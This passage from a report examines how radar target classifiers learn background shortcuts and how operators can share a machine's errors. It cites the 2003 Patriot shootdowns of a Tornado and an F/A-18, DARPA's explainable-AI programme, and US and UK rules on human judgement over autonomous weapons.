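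Training on more radar images didn't remove the shortcut. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, still scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on the same-scene ATRNet-STAR test. It matched the ordinary network on whole images, so the difference again didn't show up in the standard score.

Shaya also studied what happens when a military's reference library has gaps. In one test, 30 types had training images from the angle used in the test, while the other 10 had only images from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9.0 percent of the images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images from the test angle. It assigned 89.5 percent of the 10 types' images to one of the 30 better-covered types, more than the 75 percent expected from guessing. Shaya warns of confident misidentifications,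 but the experiment did not measure the network's confidence, and the network could not answer "unknown".

No human analysts judged the images in either study, so neither contains a shared error. Shaya's review of two decades of work on this bias doesn't mention a comparison with analysts. One may exist, perhaps in classified research, but these published results don't show whether an analyst would catch the networks' mistakes.

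The experiment would be simple to run. Suppose an analyst and a network both mistake a T-72 tank for the similar T-62. A researcher could paste the tank onto a different field and show the new image to the network and to other analysts who misread the original. If only the network's answer changes, the field probably caused its error but not the analysts'. Many networks' answers would change, since Geng and others found that swapping the background clutter in test images cut accuracy to between 50 and 60 percent.

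### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. People had programmed its criteria, so the case shows how people use a machine's classification, not how a neural network goes wrong.

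The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Patriot's criteria for identifying these missiles were broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent.

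The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The crew and the computer had reached the same wrong answer, but the crew's agreement was not independent confirmation, because their belief that the object was a missile came from the computer's symbol. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query, but it had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about. The fault contributed to the computer's classification, since the lack of a reply was one of the computer's criteria, and the unanswered query may then have looked like separate evidence for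 that classification.

The crew would have had to get independent evidence from outside the battery, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The inquiry concluded that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

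The Patriot crew had no reading of their own to compare with the machine's, whereas radiologists who adopt an AI's mistake have sometimes read the image correctly first. If a crew accepts every classification, the human check catches no errors and the joint error rate equals the machine's.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The RAF inquiry listed that failure as one of several factors, along with the broad criteria, the rules for firing and the Patriot crew's training. The difference matters for prevention because a better transponder would have saved this Tornado, but the next friendly aircraft with a faulty one would face the same criteria and a crew with the same training.

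In April 2003, Patriot missiles also killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between the three groups would add little confirmation if they were all relying on the same kind of computer classification. To find out, an investigator would need to know what each group saw before it heard from the others.

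### Explanations for military users

One possible remedy is to give operators the reasons for a classification along with the classification. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a four-year programme on such explanations, starting in 2017. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that it aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The research covered two military problems, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes pilot studies in 2018, with fuller evaluations to follow.

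Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the research teams tested whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. Performance is the measure most relevant to shared errors, since greater trust is harmful when the system is wrong. But even improved performance wouldn't show whether users and the system had been making the same errors, or for the same reasons.

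An accurate explanation might not have saved the Tornado. Patriot could have accurately displayed "flight path matches an anti-radiation missile; no reply to query", which might have made the crew even more certain. It would have been more useful to tell the crew that a descending friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could look the same.

### Rules on human judgement and testing

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define a minimum level. Weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

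The senior review doesn't cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks. A system like Patriot would probably be exempt, though it would still need realistic testing.

The testing rules mostly concern how often a weapon fails and how serious the consequences are. The directive requires tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and defines success as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Some provisions concern causes. Relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology and its data sources, testers must analyse unexpected behaviour, and operators must learn the system's limitations. But the directive doesn't require anyone to test whether operators make the same errors as the system, or why, so a weapon with a low error rate could pass even if its operators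 would accept every error it made.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update that policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The deadline was 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, which falls in early September. We found no report that the Pentagon has issued the new version.

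Other changes point towards less human involvement in each decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. In October, two officials wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which autonomous systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such evidence can show how well a system performs without showing which cues it uses. For example, a classifier that relies on the background could do well in exercises always held on the same ground.

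British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports. This requires a person to take part, as the Patriot crew did, but it doesn't specify what the person must see or how independent their judgement must be. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that officials have considered relaxing the requirement that people always choose the targets. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the minister Luke Pollard has nevertheless told Parliament that human involvement must remain, and Britain has joined United Nations work on how international law applies to these weapons.

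### What secrecy leaves unknown

The public evidence that radar classifiers can learn the background is strong, but it comes from a few collections of images. Militaries don't publish comparable tests of the systems they use, which may have the same fault or may have been built to avoid it. Shaya notes that even for MSTAR, the data collection details that might explain the background bias aren't public.

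The Patriot inquiries show that a crew can adopt a machine's error, but not how often crews do so, because investigators study the cases that end in disaster. If another crew doubted a symbol, waited and saw it change, there may be no public record of it.

Scarce data would be a problem even without secrecy. If an analyst and a classifier each misidentify 5 percent of vehicles, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about two or three images in 1,000. That is too few to study the causes of shared errors, so researchers would need far more images or deliberately difficult ones.

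A defence ministry could run such a trial privately and publish the counts without releasing any images. It could report how many vehicles the analysts and the system each misidentified, how many they both got wrong, and how many of those errors disappeared when the background changed.
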